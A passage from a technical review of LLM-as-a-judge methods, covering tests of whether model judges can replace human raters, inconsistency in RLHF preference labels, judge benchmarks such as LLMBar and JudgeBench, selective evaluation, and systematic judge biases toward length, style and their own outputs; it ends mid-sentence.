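The allowance, ε, can decide the result. Suppose a judge and an expert tie on 140 of 200 items, the expert fits the other raters better on 40, and the judge fits them better on 20. Counting ties for both, the judge's rate is 160/200, or 0.80, and the expert's is 180/200, or 0.90. With ε = 0.2, the judge only has to beat 0.70, so it wins (p ≈ 0.005) even though the expert did better twice as often as it did. With ε = 0.1, it would have to beat 0.80 and would not win. A pass means that the judge is good enough given what it saves, so anyone reporting a pass should also report the allowance.

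Calderon and colleagues also average the judge's rate from step 3 over all the raters. They call this average the advantage probability, meaning the chance that the judge fits the group at least as well as a randomly chosen rater does. They prove that a judge that always gives the majority verdict scores a perfect 1. Such a judge ties with any left-out rater who voted with the majority and beats any who didn't, because the majority verdict has more support among the remaining raters. The ideal judge under this test is therefore the popular-answer judge described above, even when the popular answer is wrong.

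Calderon and colleagues tested six models of the GPT-4o generation on ten datasets. On most datasets at least one model passed, but none did on MT-Bench. GPT-4o matched the expert majority there on 68 per cent of items and had an advantage probability of 0.77, yet it won against none of the three experts. This is only weak evidence against parity, because the sample had 120 comparisons with about two experts on each, so "the remaining raters" usually meant one person.

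The test compares the judge with one rater at a time, so researchers must know who gave each rating and should have at least 30 rated items from each person. Crowdsourced data often meet neither condition. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) drops both. It takes three human ratings for each item, replaces one with the judge's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after, repeating this on many resamples of the items. The judge passes if researchers can be statistically confident that the swap increases disagreement by less than 10 per cent.

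The study covered 18 models and 20 datasets, though not every model was tested on every dataset. Of the 201 combinations of model and dataset, 71 passed with a standard prompt (35 per cent) and 95 passed with the prompt that suited each model best (47 per cent). Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt.

One of those datasets, CIFAR-10H, consists of small photographs with known correct labels, so Omar and colleagues could check whether the judges that pass are also accurate. People labelled 94 per cent of the photographs correctly. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least that accurate, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. Premise 2 works as intended here because people were all trying to give the correct label, and agreement with them identified the accurate judges.

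### What passing proves when people barely agree

Judgements of persuasiveness are a harder case. Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026), in *STATe-of-Thoughts*, used GPT-5-mini to rank thousands of generated arguments for a ban on single-use plastics. To check the ranking, they recruited 310 people and asked each to pick the more persuasive argument in ten pairs from a pool of 50. Removing duplicate entries and people who failed an attention check left 288 participants.

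GPT-5-mini agreed with the human majority on 72 per cent of the pairs, and its advantage probability was 0.841. Two people agreed with each other only 56.0 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.118. Bamberger and colleagues concluded that, for this topic and judge, the model's signal is "well aligned with human judgment". They did not report a pass, because each person had rated only ten pairs, too few for the separate tests to produce a meaningful count of wins.

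An advantage probability of 0.841 is less impressive than it sounds, because even random choices score well above zero. With two options, the judge loses an item only if it picks the minority option and the left-out person picks the majority one. On average, 65.2 per cent of people chose the majority option. A coin flip picks the minority option half the time, so it loses about 0.5 × 0.652 = 33 per cent of items and scores 0.67. Another participant disagrees with the left-out person 44 per cent of the time and loses in half of those cases, which gives a score of 0.78.

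| In the judge's place | Match with the majority | Advantage probability |
|---|---|---|
| A coin | 50% | about 0.67 |
| Another participant | 65% | about 0.78 |
| GPT-5-mini | 72% | 0.84 |
| The majority verdict itself | 100% | 1.00 |

GPT-5-mini appears to be somewhat better than one more participant at predicting what most people will find persuasive, but one more participant is not very informative. If every pair split 65 to 35, a vote among three people would match the wider majority about 72 per cent of the time, the same as the model. Five people would reach about 76 per cent, and a larger group would do better still. A developer can't improve GPT-5-mini's accuracy much by asking it repeatedly, because it mostly gives the same verdict each time. It can stand in for one rater, or perhaps three, but not for the panel of 288.

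The model's confidence did not help much either. On pairs that it had earlier ranked far apart, it matched the majority 75 per cent of the time, but people still agreed with each other on only 58 per cent.

Low human agreement also weakens the formal tests. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a judge that answered at random could pass only when alpha among people was below 0.1. The margin is a fraction of the existing disagreement, so it grows as people agree less. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend their test only where alpha is at least 0.2. Alpha was lower than that in most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs, including 0.12 for one set of images, 0.04 for videos and 0.01 for synthetic speech. A judge that passes on such data can replace a rater without much loss, because the rater's labels carried little shared information.

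Low agreement between people doesn't guarantee that a judge will pass, though, and a judge can still pass when agreement is high. On a persuasion dataset where people had an alpha of 0.31, swapping in any of the 11 judges that Omar and colleagues tested cut alpha to 0.18 or less, and none passed. GPT-5-mini's encouraging result may be specific to the topic it was tested on.

### Labels with no settled preference behind them

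All these comparisons assume that a label records what somebody prefers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that it often may not. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) means training a model on people's judgements.

Ghafouri and colleagues start from survey research. Since the 1960s, researchers have found that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that some give nearly random answers when asked again months later. People also form preferences on the spot from whatever stands out, so they may choose differently when a 90 per cent survival rate is described as a 10 per cent mortality rate. A rater comparing two chatbot answers has to respond even without a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues expect the problem to be small when one answer is plainly better, and larger for questions of harm, neutrality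 or emotional support.

Some people in PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot answers on a 100-point scale, rated the same thing more than once. One person scored a simple exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Across 683 identical or nearly identical pairs, the same person's scores differed by at least 15 points in 20 per cent of cases.

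Ghafouri and colleagues then read the 44 unstable cases in which the content was identical. They attributed 25 to the lack of any real preference and 14 to preferences made up on the spot. These counts depend on the researchers' own reading of the content. They cover only unstable cases, so they do not show that over half of all labels reflect no real preference.

In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts were the same request in different words. In 16.7 per cent of cases, the same person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

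The less consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13.2 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half, so these inconsistencies did not cancel out. Removing the highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts. A model judge that matched the original majority perfectly would match the filtered majority on only about 81 per cent of prompts. Choosing which raters to keep can matter as much as the differences between judges that agreement studies report.

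However, filtering for consistency may not give a truer standard. A rater who scores almost everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may partly select for severe raters. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting would produce a better reward model.

One can also argue for keeping unstable labels. Someone who picks answer A three times out of four has a weak preference for A, which a model can reasonably learn. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this argument for preferences that people form on the spot from relevant considerations, but not for answers that reflect no preference or that depend on wording or order, because a model trained on those learns the quirks of the questionnaire.

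Researchers working on pluralistic alignment, which aims to make AI systems serve people with differing values, object to treating disagreement as noise. Two people may rate a blunt answer differently because one values frankness and the other tact, and both may give the same ratings next year. The majority verdict is a poor target in such cases, even if every label is sincere. In the example with a 75 to 25 split, a judge that always sides with the majority would never satisfy a quarter of people, yet it would agree with people 12.5 points more often than they agree with each other.

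The replacement tests can pass a judge that ignores a minority of raters. Omar and colleagues simulated a larger and a smaller group of raters, each with its own correct answers. A judge that followed the larger group usually passed, while one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated the pool. They suggest running the test within each group when the groups can be identified from the data. When they can't, a stricter version of the test also fails any judge that makes the panel noticeably more uniform than people are.

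Asking the same people twice lets researchers estimate how much disagreement comes from wavering and how much from lasting differences. With the 75 to 25 split, if everyone wavers in the same way, choosing A three times out of four, people will repeat their own verdict 62.5 per cent of the time, which is also how often two different people will agree. If everyone holds a firm view, people will repeat their verdict every time, but two different people will still agree only 62.5 per cent of the time. The check can't show whether consistent raters are answering the same question, since one may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean supportive. It also needs repeated ratings, and Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms partly because raters in the more widely used preference datasets rarely see the same output twice.

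## Clear and close comparisons

Premise 3 is that model judges and people disagree mostly when two answers are nearly equal in quality, so a wrong label does little harm. To test this, researchers need to tell close comparisons from clear ones. They use three methods, which do not always agree on which comparisons are close.

A comparison can count as clear in three ways. The first is stated strength, where a rater says that an answer is "much better" rather than "slightly better". The second is panel consensus, where nearly everyone on a panel chooses the same answer. The third is a wide win-rate gap, which is the difference between two systems' shares of wins over a whole test. If the gap is wide, every comparison between those systems counts as clear, even one in which the weaker system wrote the better answer.

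If two answers are identical except that one misspells a word, almost everyone on a panel would choose the correct spelling, but few would call that answer much better. If someone asks for advice after a death in the family, and one answer is frank while the other is gentle, the panel may state strong preferences without reaching a consensus, with half calling the frank answer much better and half the gentle one.

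Small panels also make consensus look more common than it is. If a quarter of people prefer answer B, four raters picked at random will still be unanimous 32 per cent of the time.

### From a gap in quality to a choice

Premise 3 is most plausible under the Bradley–Terry formula from the first section, which converts the difference in reward between two answers into the probability that a person prefers the better one. Suppose a person and a judge both choose with these probabilities, and the judge loses the difference in reward each time it picks the worse answer.

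| Gap in reward | Judge picks the better answer | Judge and person agree | Average loss per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 50% | 0.09 |
| 1.3 | 79% | 66% | 0.28 |
| 3 | 95% | 91% | 0.14 |

Even in this idealised case, the average loss is highest at a gap of about 1.3, not on the closest comparisons. At that gap the judge picks the worse answer one time in five, and the difference between the answers is large enough to matter. Consistent with the premise, the judge is often wrong at a gap of 0.2 but loses little each time, and it is seldom wrong at a gap of 3.

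The formula also puts all answers on a single scale. If people split evenly, the gap is zero, whether they are indifferent or feel strongly in opposite directions. The gap reflects how reliably people prefer one answer, which can be quite different from how much the choice matters. Suppose two answers explain how much of a medicine to give a child, and one has a misplaced decimal point. Raters who miss the error may split evenly, so the comparison would count as close under Bradley–Terry, even though a wrong label would reward a dangerous answer.

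### What a wide win-rate gap shows

The best-known evidence for premise 3 comes from Zheng and colleagues, who calculated GPT-4's agreement with people separately for each pair of MT-Bench's six systems, leaving out ties. Agreement rose from 70 per cent to nearly 100 per cent as the gap between the two systems' win rates widened.

Much of that rise could happen without anyone reading the answers. Suppose a person and a judge each choose system A 95 per cent of the time, regardless of the item. They will both choose A on 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25 per cent of items and both choose B on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 per cent, so they will agree on 90.5 per cent. If they each choose A 99 per cent of the time, they will agree on about 98 per cent.

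The informative cases are the upsets, where the weaker system wrote the better answer. In 100 comparisons, this person and this judge would each report five upsets. If they agree on 90 comparisons, they share no upsets, and if they agree on 96, they share three. Agreement of nearly 100 per cent would therefore show that the judge finds most of the same upsets as the person, but MT-Bench is too small to establish such agreement. Its 859 first-turn comparisons without ties cover 15 pairs of systems, an average of 57 each, so if one system in a pair wins 95 per cent of the time, there are only about three upsets to check.

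The 70 per cent agreement on closely matched systems is more informative. Two judges who ignored the answers would agree on about half of those comparisons, so GPT-4 must have responded to something in the answers that people also responded to.

Kappa does not always remove the problem. Suppose the stronger system's answer appears first in half the comparisons, and researchers record each verdict as "first" or "second". The two verdicts are equally common, so chance agreement is 50 per cent. The person and judge who favour system A without reading would get a kappa of (0.905 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.81. To avoid this, researchers have to record which system won and calculate kappa separately for each pair of systems.

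*Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which used newer models, tested AI agents that talk with people who have dementia and compared a model judge's preferences with the majority of human raters. Kappa was 0.64 over all comparisons, which does not show how well the judge did on the close ones. The human raters agreed with each other less on those, with a kappa of 0.43 when the paper's own agent faced GPT-5.4. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.66 between the judge's score differences and the direction of the human vote, and presents this as a sign that the judge captures how strong a preference is. It may, but a judge that usually picked the side the raters preferred would produce a positive correlation even if the size of its score differences meant nothing.

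This matters little to a developer who only wants to rank systems. If one system is far better, the judge will put it first even if it misses a few cases where the weaker system gave the better answer. But each training label concerns a single pair of answers, and in the usual training loop the policy writes both, so there is no gap between systems. The high agreement that Zheng and colleagues found on comparisons between unequal systems is therefore only weak evidence about the labels used in training.

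### What raters say and what panels agree on

Several datasets record how strongly raters prefer one answer to another. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, is one of the largest. It contains more than 40,000 pairs of answers, each judged by three to five raters. The raters could call either answer slightly better, better or much better, or reject both, but they could not choose a tie.

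Wang and colleagues removed much of the disagreement between raters before measuring their agreement on this scale. For each pair, they kept only the three ratings closest to each other, and they dropped the pair if those three still differed by more than two points on a scale from −3 to 3. They name this filtering as one reason for the high kappa of 0.89, calculated with a version that penalises large differences more than small ones.

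Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, show how much removing contested pairs can raise measured agreement. They had 33 students compare 720 pairs of answers, with two students on each pair. The students chose the better answer and said whether it was a little or much better. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.43. Removing the most contested 13 per cent of pairs raised it to 0.72. In each of these pairs, the two students preferred different answers and at least one called their choice much better.

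Raters also disagree strongly in larger datasets. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual ratings behind MultiPref, where four raters judged each of about 10,000 pairs of answers, and HelpSteer2, where three to five raters scored each answer from 1 to 5. In 11 per cent of all MultiPref pairs, some raters significantly preferred one answer and others significantly preferred the other. The figure was 15 per cent in HelpSteer2, where a difference of two or more points counted as a significant preference.

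Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the contested pairs to find out why raters disagreed. The most common factor was length, which played a part in 38 per cent of the MultiPref cases and 44 per cent of those from HelpSteer2. In one case, raters had to choose between a 356-word answer and a 53-word answer to a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. Errors in the answers played a part in only 14 and 24 per cent of cases, respectively. A rater who calls one answer "much better" is often expressing a taste, and a rater with different tastes may prefer the other answer just as confidently.

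The vendor that employs raters may also affect how readily they use the strong labels. In the HelpSteer3 data, raters working through Scale AI mostly called the preferred answer "better", while those working through Translated gave more hedged judgements. Wang and colleagues suspect the raters were trained differently, though Translated's raters also worked on different prompts, which may have been easier for the models.

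How strongly people say they prefer an answer still carries some information, since people in the repeat test described earlier stood by their "much better" verdicts more often than their "slightly better" ones. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's experiment, models' labels matched people's moderately on which answer was better but poorly on how much better. However, the largest of those models had 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and agreement with people increased with model size. The labels were also based mainly on the probability each model assigned to the two answers. The result is a reason to test a judge's strength ratings before relying on them, but it doesn't show that current judges cannot give good ones.

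#### Whether judges notice a split

If a panel is divided, a good judge should call a tie more often, or at least favour the winner less strongly. Zhang and colleagues checked this with a model judge that could declare ties. The table shows how often the judge named a winner.

| Human ratings of the pair | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Raters agreed on the better answer | 73.1% | 64.6% |
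| Most raters called a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Raters disagreed | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Raters disagreed strongly | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge picked a winner about as often when raters disagreed strongly as when they agreed, so it could not identify which pairs of answers would divide people. It did label many ties correctly, so it could often identify when two answers were alike.

Reward models had the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a small difference in reward could identify the pairs of answers on which raters strongly disagreed. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. Training on such rewards would push a policy about as strongly towards one side of a controversial question as towards an answer everyone prefers. Models that predicted a spread of opinions for each answer did better, scoring between 0.55 and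 0.65.

A choice can be important even when the panel is divided. One contested prompt asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer refused and the other complied. When raters disagreed about whether a model should comply with a potentially harmful request, the judge chose compliance 68 per cent of the time and refusal 18 per cent. Under Premise 3, these would be close comparisons, where errors matter little, yet a developer would care a great deal about which answer the judge chose.

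#### Whether errors gather where people disagree

The first half of premise 3, that judges' errors fall mainly on close comparisons, has better support. In the study of persuasive arguments discussed in the previous section, Bamberger and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini matched the majority more often when the human vote was less evenly split. The correlation was modest (0.30) and came mostly from arguments that the model had earlier ranked far apart, where it was 0.61.

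*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports a stronger pattern for judges classifying accuracy. With the simplest prompt, the judges were right 96.6 per cent of the time overall but only 61.8 per cent of the time on an "ambiguous" subset, which produced 359 of their 406 errors. This subset accounted for 106 of GLM-5.3's 121 errors, but only 42 of the 63 that Claude Haiku 4.5 made at its default setting. The figures may not carry over to preferences, because classifying accuracy is a different task from choosing the better of two answers.

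When a rater's choice differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues also showed the rater GPT-4's verdict and asked whether it was reasonable. Raters said yes in 75 per cent of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34 per cent. Either choice therefore seems to have been defensible in many of the disagreements. But a fluent explanation can lead people to abandon a sound verdict, and in the other quarter of cases raters still didn't accept GPT-4's reasoning after seeing it.

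### Clear cases that judges get wrong

Some comparisons have a right answer, which makes it possible to look for clear cases that judges get wrong. Two benchmarks collect such cases.

*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers in which one does what the user asked and the other doesn't. In the 319 adversarial pairs, the wrong answer is meant to be attractive. To make most of these, the researchers found or wrote a second instruction that resembled the original. A relatively weak model answered the original, and usually a stronger model or a person answered the second. If the original asked for three facts about Rome, for instance, the wrong answer might be a polished history of the city. The researchers then threw out the pairs that ChatGPT-based judges mostly got right and checked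 the rest by hand.

Careful readers found these comparisons clear. Two experts who had not helped to write them agreed on 95 per cent of a sample of 60 adversarial pairs. GPT-4 with a plain prompt was right on 73.1 per cent of the set. Zeng and colleagues raised this to 82.8 per cent by telling it to put the instruction first and having it write its own criteria and answer before judging.

Reward models did much worse. Of the two that Dubois and colleagues had released with AlpacaFarm, the one trained on simulated labels picked the correct answer in 31.1 per cent of the adversarial pairs, and the one trained on human labels did so in 38.0 per cent. Both were below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Even the model trained on human labels scored a polished answer to the wrong question higher than the correct answer more often than not.

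The other benchmark, *JudgeBench*, tests factual and logical correctness. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. For each question, they paired a right answer with a wrong one. Because the same model wrote both, style is little help in telling which is right. In one pair, the two answers calculate the capacity of a noisy communication channel in almost the same way, but one gets the correct 0.5 bits and the other gets 0.7925.

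Many people could not tell which of those answers is right without working through the problem. A panel of ordinary raters might favour whichever answer looked more thorough, or might split, which would make the pair look close even though one answer is correct and the other is useless.

GPT-4o scored 50.9 per cent on the benchmark's 350 pairs with a plain prompt and 56.6 per cent with a more elaborate one. Tan and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as wrong. A judge that guessed at random each time would contradict itself on half the pairs and score 25 per cent, so their description of the lower score as no better than random guessing is a little harsh.

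Scores have risen a great deal since then.

| Judge | LLMBar, ordinary pairs | LLMBar, adversarial pairs | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.0% | 70.7% | 56.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 72.2% | 64.3% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | – | – | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | 95.6% |

The last figure comes from Norman and colleagues' 2026 tests and the others from Tan and colleagues, who used the strict two-order scoring on LLMBar as well. GPT-4o's failures therefore don't show what a current judge can do. Newer models have probably improved on LLMBar too, since following instructions is one of the skills developers train hardest.

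A high score on JudgeBench shows only that a judge can tell right answers from wrong ones when both come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Tan and colleagues also built a second set of pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. Sonnet's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3 per cent on GPT-4o's pairs to 44.8 per cent on its own. A model's accuracy as a judge was close to its accuracy at solving the same problems (56.6 against 54.6 per cent for GPT-4o, and 64.3 against 64.6 per cent for Sonnet). Developers now need verdicts on the answers of current models, including wrong answers to problems that the judge may not be able to solve either.

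The reward models used in training may lag further behind. The best conventional reward model that Wang and colleagues trained on their HelpSteer3 data reached 73.7 per cent on JudgeBench in 2025. A version that wrote a critique before scoring reached 78.6 per cent when they averaged 32 attempts, but even one attempt took over 100 times as much computation as the conventional model.

Neither benchmark shows how often such errors occur in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately sought difficult pairs. Even the older judges did well on LLMBar's ordinary pairs, which come from existing preference datasets. The benchmarks do rule out the strong form of premise 3, that a clear difference in worth guarantees a correct verdict. They also show different kinds of failure, since judges that err on LLMBar miss something careful people see, while the differences in JudgeBench may be hard for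 people to see as well.

### Letting a judge decline

If judges are more reliable on some comparisons than on others, a developer can keep only the verdicts that are likely to be right. This approach is called selective evaluation, and *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) proposes a version of it.

1. Prompt the judge five times, each time with five example choices made by a different human annotator. Average the probabilities it gives to each answer, and take the higher average as its confidence. If the five simulated annotators give answer A probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.85, 0.8 and 0.4, the confidence in A is 0.78.
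2. Collect a few hundred comparisons with human labels. Start by accepting only the judge's most confident verdicts, then lower the threshold for as long as the rate of disagreement with the human labels is reliably below a chosen limit.
3. Accept new verdicts that reach the threshold, and pass the other comparisons to a stronger judge with its own threshold.
4. If the strongest judge isn't confident enough either, abstain. People can then judge the comparison, or the developer can leave it out.

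Step 2 includes the word "reliably" because the true rate of disagreement can be higher than the observed rate. Suppose the judge disagrees with people on 20 of 200 accepted comparisons. The observed rate is 10 per cent, but the upper limit at 90 per cent confidence is about 13 per cent. A developer who can tolerate 15 per cent disagreement could use this acceptance threshold, but one who can tolerate only 10 per cent could not.

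Jung and colleagues tested the method on votes from Chatbot Arena with a target of 85 per cent agreement. GPT-4 agreed with people on about 78 per cent of the comparisons when it judged them all. The selective system tried Mistral-7B first, then GPT-3.5, then GPT-4. It judged 63 per cent of the comparisons and met the target in 91 per cent of 1,000 random splits of the data. GPT-4 supplied only 17.5 per cent of the system's verdicts. When the researchers instead gave GPT-4 a threshold that just met the target on the labelled comparisons, with no margin for error, it met the target in only 54 per cent of the splits.

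The system mostly abstained where people were less united. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human votes on each comparison and found that the majority's share averaged 90.2 per cent where the system gave a verdict and 81.5 per cent where it abstained. If people had voted at random in panels of that size, the majority's share would have averaged only 69 to 75 per cent, so the system also abstained on some comparisons that people found fairly clear. Dropping those comparisons would lose useful labels.

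#### What the guarantee covers

Jung and colleagues prove that, with these settings, the chosen thresholds have at least a 90 per cent chance of making the system agree with the human label on at least 85 per cent of the comparisons it accepts. Because that 85 per cent is an average over the accepted comparisons, the remaining 15 per cent could all be of one kind, such as polished answers to the wrong question, if those were rare enough in the labelled sample to fit within the limit.

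The guarantee also covers agreement with people, not correctness. If most raters prefer the wrong answer and the judge confidently picks it too, that counts as a success. The human label was a single user's verdict in the Arena test, and it is the majority verdict when there are several raters.

The proof assumes that the labelled comparisons are a random sample of those the judge will evaluate later. Jung and colleagues tried breaking this assumption by setting the thresholds on answers from some models and testing on answers from others. The system still met its target more than 90 per cent of the time, but none of those models had been trained against the judge.

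Later methods offer different guarantees under similar names. *SCOPE* (2026) also limits the error rate among accepted verdicts, assuming that the labelled and new comparisons are interchangeable. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) counts an abstention as zero error, which makes its limit easier to meet. Under a limit of 10 per cent, a judge that abstained on half of all comparisons could be wrong on 20 per cent of the rest. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) extends the approach to choices among more than two answers.

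### Where premise 3 holds

Panel consensus gives premise 3 its best support. Judges tend to depart from the majority more often when the majority is small, and for ordinary matters of taste those errors do little harm. A label for the less popular answer pleases 10 percentage points fewer people than the right label when they split 55 to 45, but 90 points fewer when they split 95 to 5.

That reasoning works only if the raters could see what was wrong with each answer and nobody had much more at stake than anyone else. It applies better to two competent travel itineraries than to two plausible proofs or a decision about whether to refuse. A developer relying on it therefore needs several independent ratings per comparison, from people able to check the answers. A single rating of "much better" is a weak substitute, since another rater may prefer the other answer just as strongly. A wide gap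 in win rate between two systems supports only their ranking.

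## Errors that lean the same way

Premise 4 is that a judge's errors are random and favour each side equally often, so they average out over enough labels. This cannot be tested with an agreement rate, which measures how often the judge is wrong but not which answers its errors favour. Errors that systematically favour one kind of answer, such as the longer one, do not average out.

Suppose people compare systems A and B on 100 prompts and prefer A on 55 of them. Two judges each disagree with people on 20 prompts.

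| | A's wins given to B | B's wins given to A | Total wins for A | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 55 | – |
| Judge with scattered errors | 11 | 9 | 53 | 80% |
| Judge that favours B | 20 | 0 | 35 | 80% |

The judge with scattered errors understates A's lead but still ranks A first. The other judge would put B ahead by 65 to 35. On 10,000 prompts, A's share would settle near 53 per cent with the first judge and 35 per cent with the second, so a larger test would only make the second judge's wrong result look more certain.

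### Which way judges lean

A judge's bias distorts a ranking only if it correlates with some difference between the systems, and position bias usually doesn't. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, asked people and eight frontier models where an advertisement should go in a chatbot's answer. When the two versions of an answer swapped places, the models gave inconsistent verdicts on 31 per cent of comparisons on average, and even the most consistent model did so on 24 per cent. On overall preference, six of the eight leaned towards the version they read second, and one towards the first. If a developer randomises the order, the bias favours every system equally often and acts like random noise.

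Randomising the order of the answers can't remove a preference for length, because an answer is equally long in either position. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons in which researchers had chosen between two answers to a scientific question. They estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen, with the other features held constant. Length had no clear effect on people's choices, but the judges Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 strongly preferred longer answers. Adding a sentence to the prompt to counter length bias left at least 97 per cent of each judge's verdicts unchanged.

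The judges also exaggerated one of the researchers' preferences. A one-standard-deviation lead in the diversity of sources raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points with people and by 5.2 to 7.5 points with the four judges. The judges could see that citations were there but, unlike people, could not open the sources. The judges did not share a preference on the number of citations. People slightly preferred fewer (−3.5 points), a judge called Skywork strongly preferred fewer (−12.8), and two others showed no clear effect.

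The best-known evidence that judges put style before correctness comes from *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024), which altered a model's answers and measured how far its score fell with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the score by 13 per cent, compressing the answers lowered it by 63 per cent, and a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96 per cent. The comparison is a little unfair, since sarcasm ran through the whole answer and the error affected one fact. In a separate test with four judges, models' style scores had a correlation of 0.999 with their overall scores, against 0.88 for correctness. The judges gave both kinds of score together, though, so their overall impression may have influenced the style score.

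Researchers have also reported since 2023 that models favour their own text. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, tested for this using three models' answers to health questions. Two of those models came from the same families as some of the judges. They measured how much better a judge rated its own family's answer than the other answers to the same question, then subtracted the preferences of people and of the other judges. The remaining favouritism was at most 0.035 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. But this calculation also removes any preference that all the judges share, so it can't rule out that they all favour the way language models write.

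### What users and judges reward in the same reports

Sun and colleagues gave three judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and MiMo V2.6 Pro) 500 pairs of reports from the data-analysis website described in the first section. Users had already voted on these pairs, so their choices can be compared directly with the judges'. The table shows how often users and judges chose the report that had more of a given feature, or that took less time to produce. Tool calls are the steps in which the AI agent runs code or opens a file.

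| Feature of the report | Users chose it | Judges chose it, on average |
|---|---|---|
| More figures | 69.7% | 56.7% |
| More pages | 68.9% | 57.6% |
| More tool calls | 60.6% | 67.9% |
| More generated files | 64.9% | 71.7% |
| Shorter running time | 37.4% | 31.1% |

Here, people were more drawn to long reports than the judges were. The gap for word count was only 2.9 points, so the extra pages probably appealed because of their figures. A developer therefore can't assume that judges overrate length and apply a standard correction. The developer has to measure the judges' bias against people on the material in question.

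The old finding about style also seems to reverse. In 37 of the 500 pairs, the judges agreed that one report was more correct and the other had better figures. The judges chose the more correct report in 68 to 78 per cent of these pairs, while users chose it in 40.5 per cent (15 of 37). However, the judges also decided which report was more correct, so some users may have disagreed with them about that rather than cared more about figures.

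The three judges agreed with users almost equally often, on 66.2 to 67.2 per cent of pairs. But when Sun and colleagues ranked the 12 models by each judge's votes, the correlation with the users' ranking was 0.643 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.455 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Part of that gap may be chance, because 500 pairs give each model only about 83 appearances. Still, neither ranking matches the users' closely enough to replace it.

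### Same observations, different priorities

A judge may lean because it detects different qualities in the answers than other judges do, or because it gives the same qualities different weight. To separate these causes, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, had 21 models compare 50,013 pairs of answers, first overall and then on 87 attributes such as clarity, correctness and level of detail. They counted an attribute verdict only if it stayed the same when the order of the answers was swapped, and left two models with severe position bias out of the main comparison. Two judges agreed on 91.9 per cent of attributes when they chose the same winner, and still agreed on 85.9 per cent when they chose different winners.

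In one pair of answers, the user wanted a home workout. All 19 remaining judges rated answer B more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent verdict on insight rated answer A more insightful. The 19 judges split 11 to 8 on which answer was better.

Cao and colleagues also looked at cases where two judges gave definite verdicts on at least 20 of the same attributes and agreed on all of them. The judges still chose different winners 14.5 per cent of the time. They may have differed on an attribute that the comparison missed, but they also seem to have different priorities. The researchers estimated how much each attribute counted towards a judge's choices, and the weights were nearly the same in both halves of that judge's data (a reliability of 0.91 to 0.99). The average correlation between different judges' weights was only 0.61. A judge's priorities are therefore stable, and where they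 differ from people's, its errors will keep leaning the same way.

Average agreement is high, but agreement on some important attributes is weaker. When judges chose different winners, they agreed on which answer was less harmful 91.5 per cent of the time, but on which was more factually accurate only 64.2 per cent of the time. Seven human raters showed a similar gap between attributes and overall choices in a small test. On 21 pairs selected because models disagreed about them, the raters agreed on 92.8 per cent of attribute verdicts but only 57.6 per cent of overall choices.

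The weight a judge gives to each attribute is easier to change than its verdicts on those attributes. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute verdicts but fitted new weights for them to the labels of each of the 17 datasets. Average agreement with labels not used in the fitting rose from 66.5 to 72.0 per cent, and all 21 judges improved. Without one dataset whose labels were unusually predictable, the gain was 4.0 points. The judges still disagreed with more than a quarter of the labels, so reweighting removes only part of the problem.

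### Why a panel of judges adds so little

Developers often try to cancel out individual leanings by taking a vote among several models, but shared errors survive the vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the loss with a formula from survey statistics. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth

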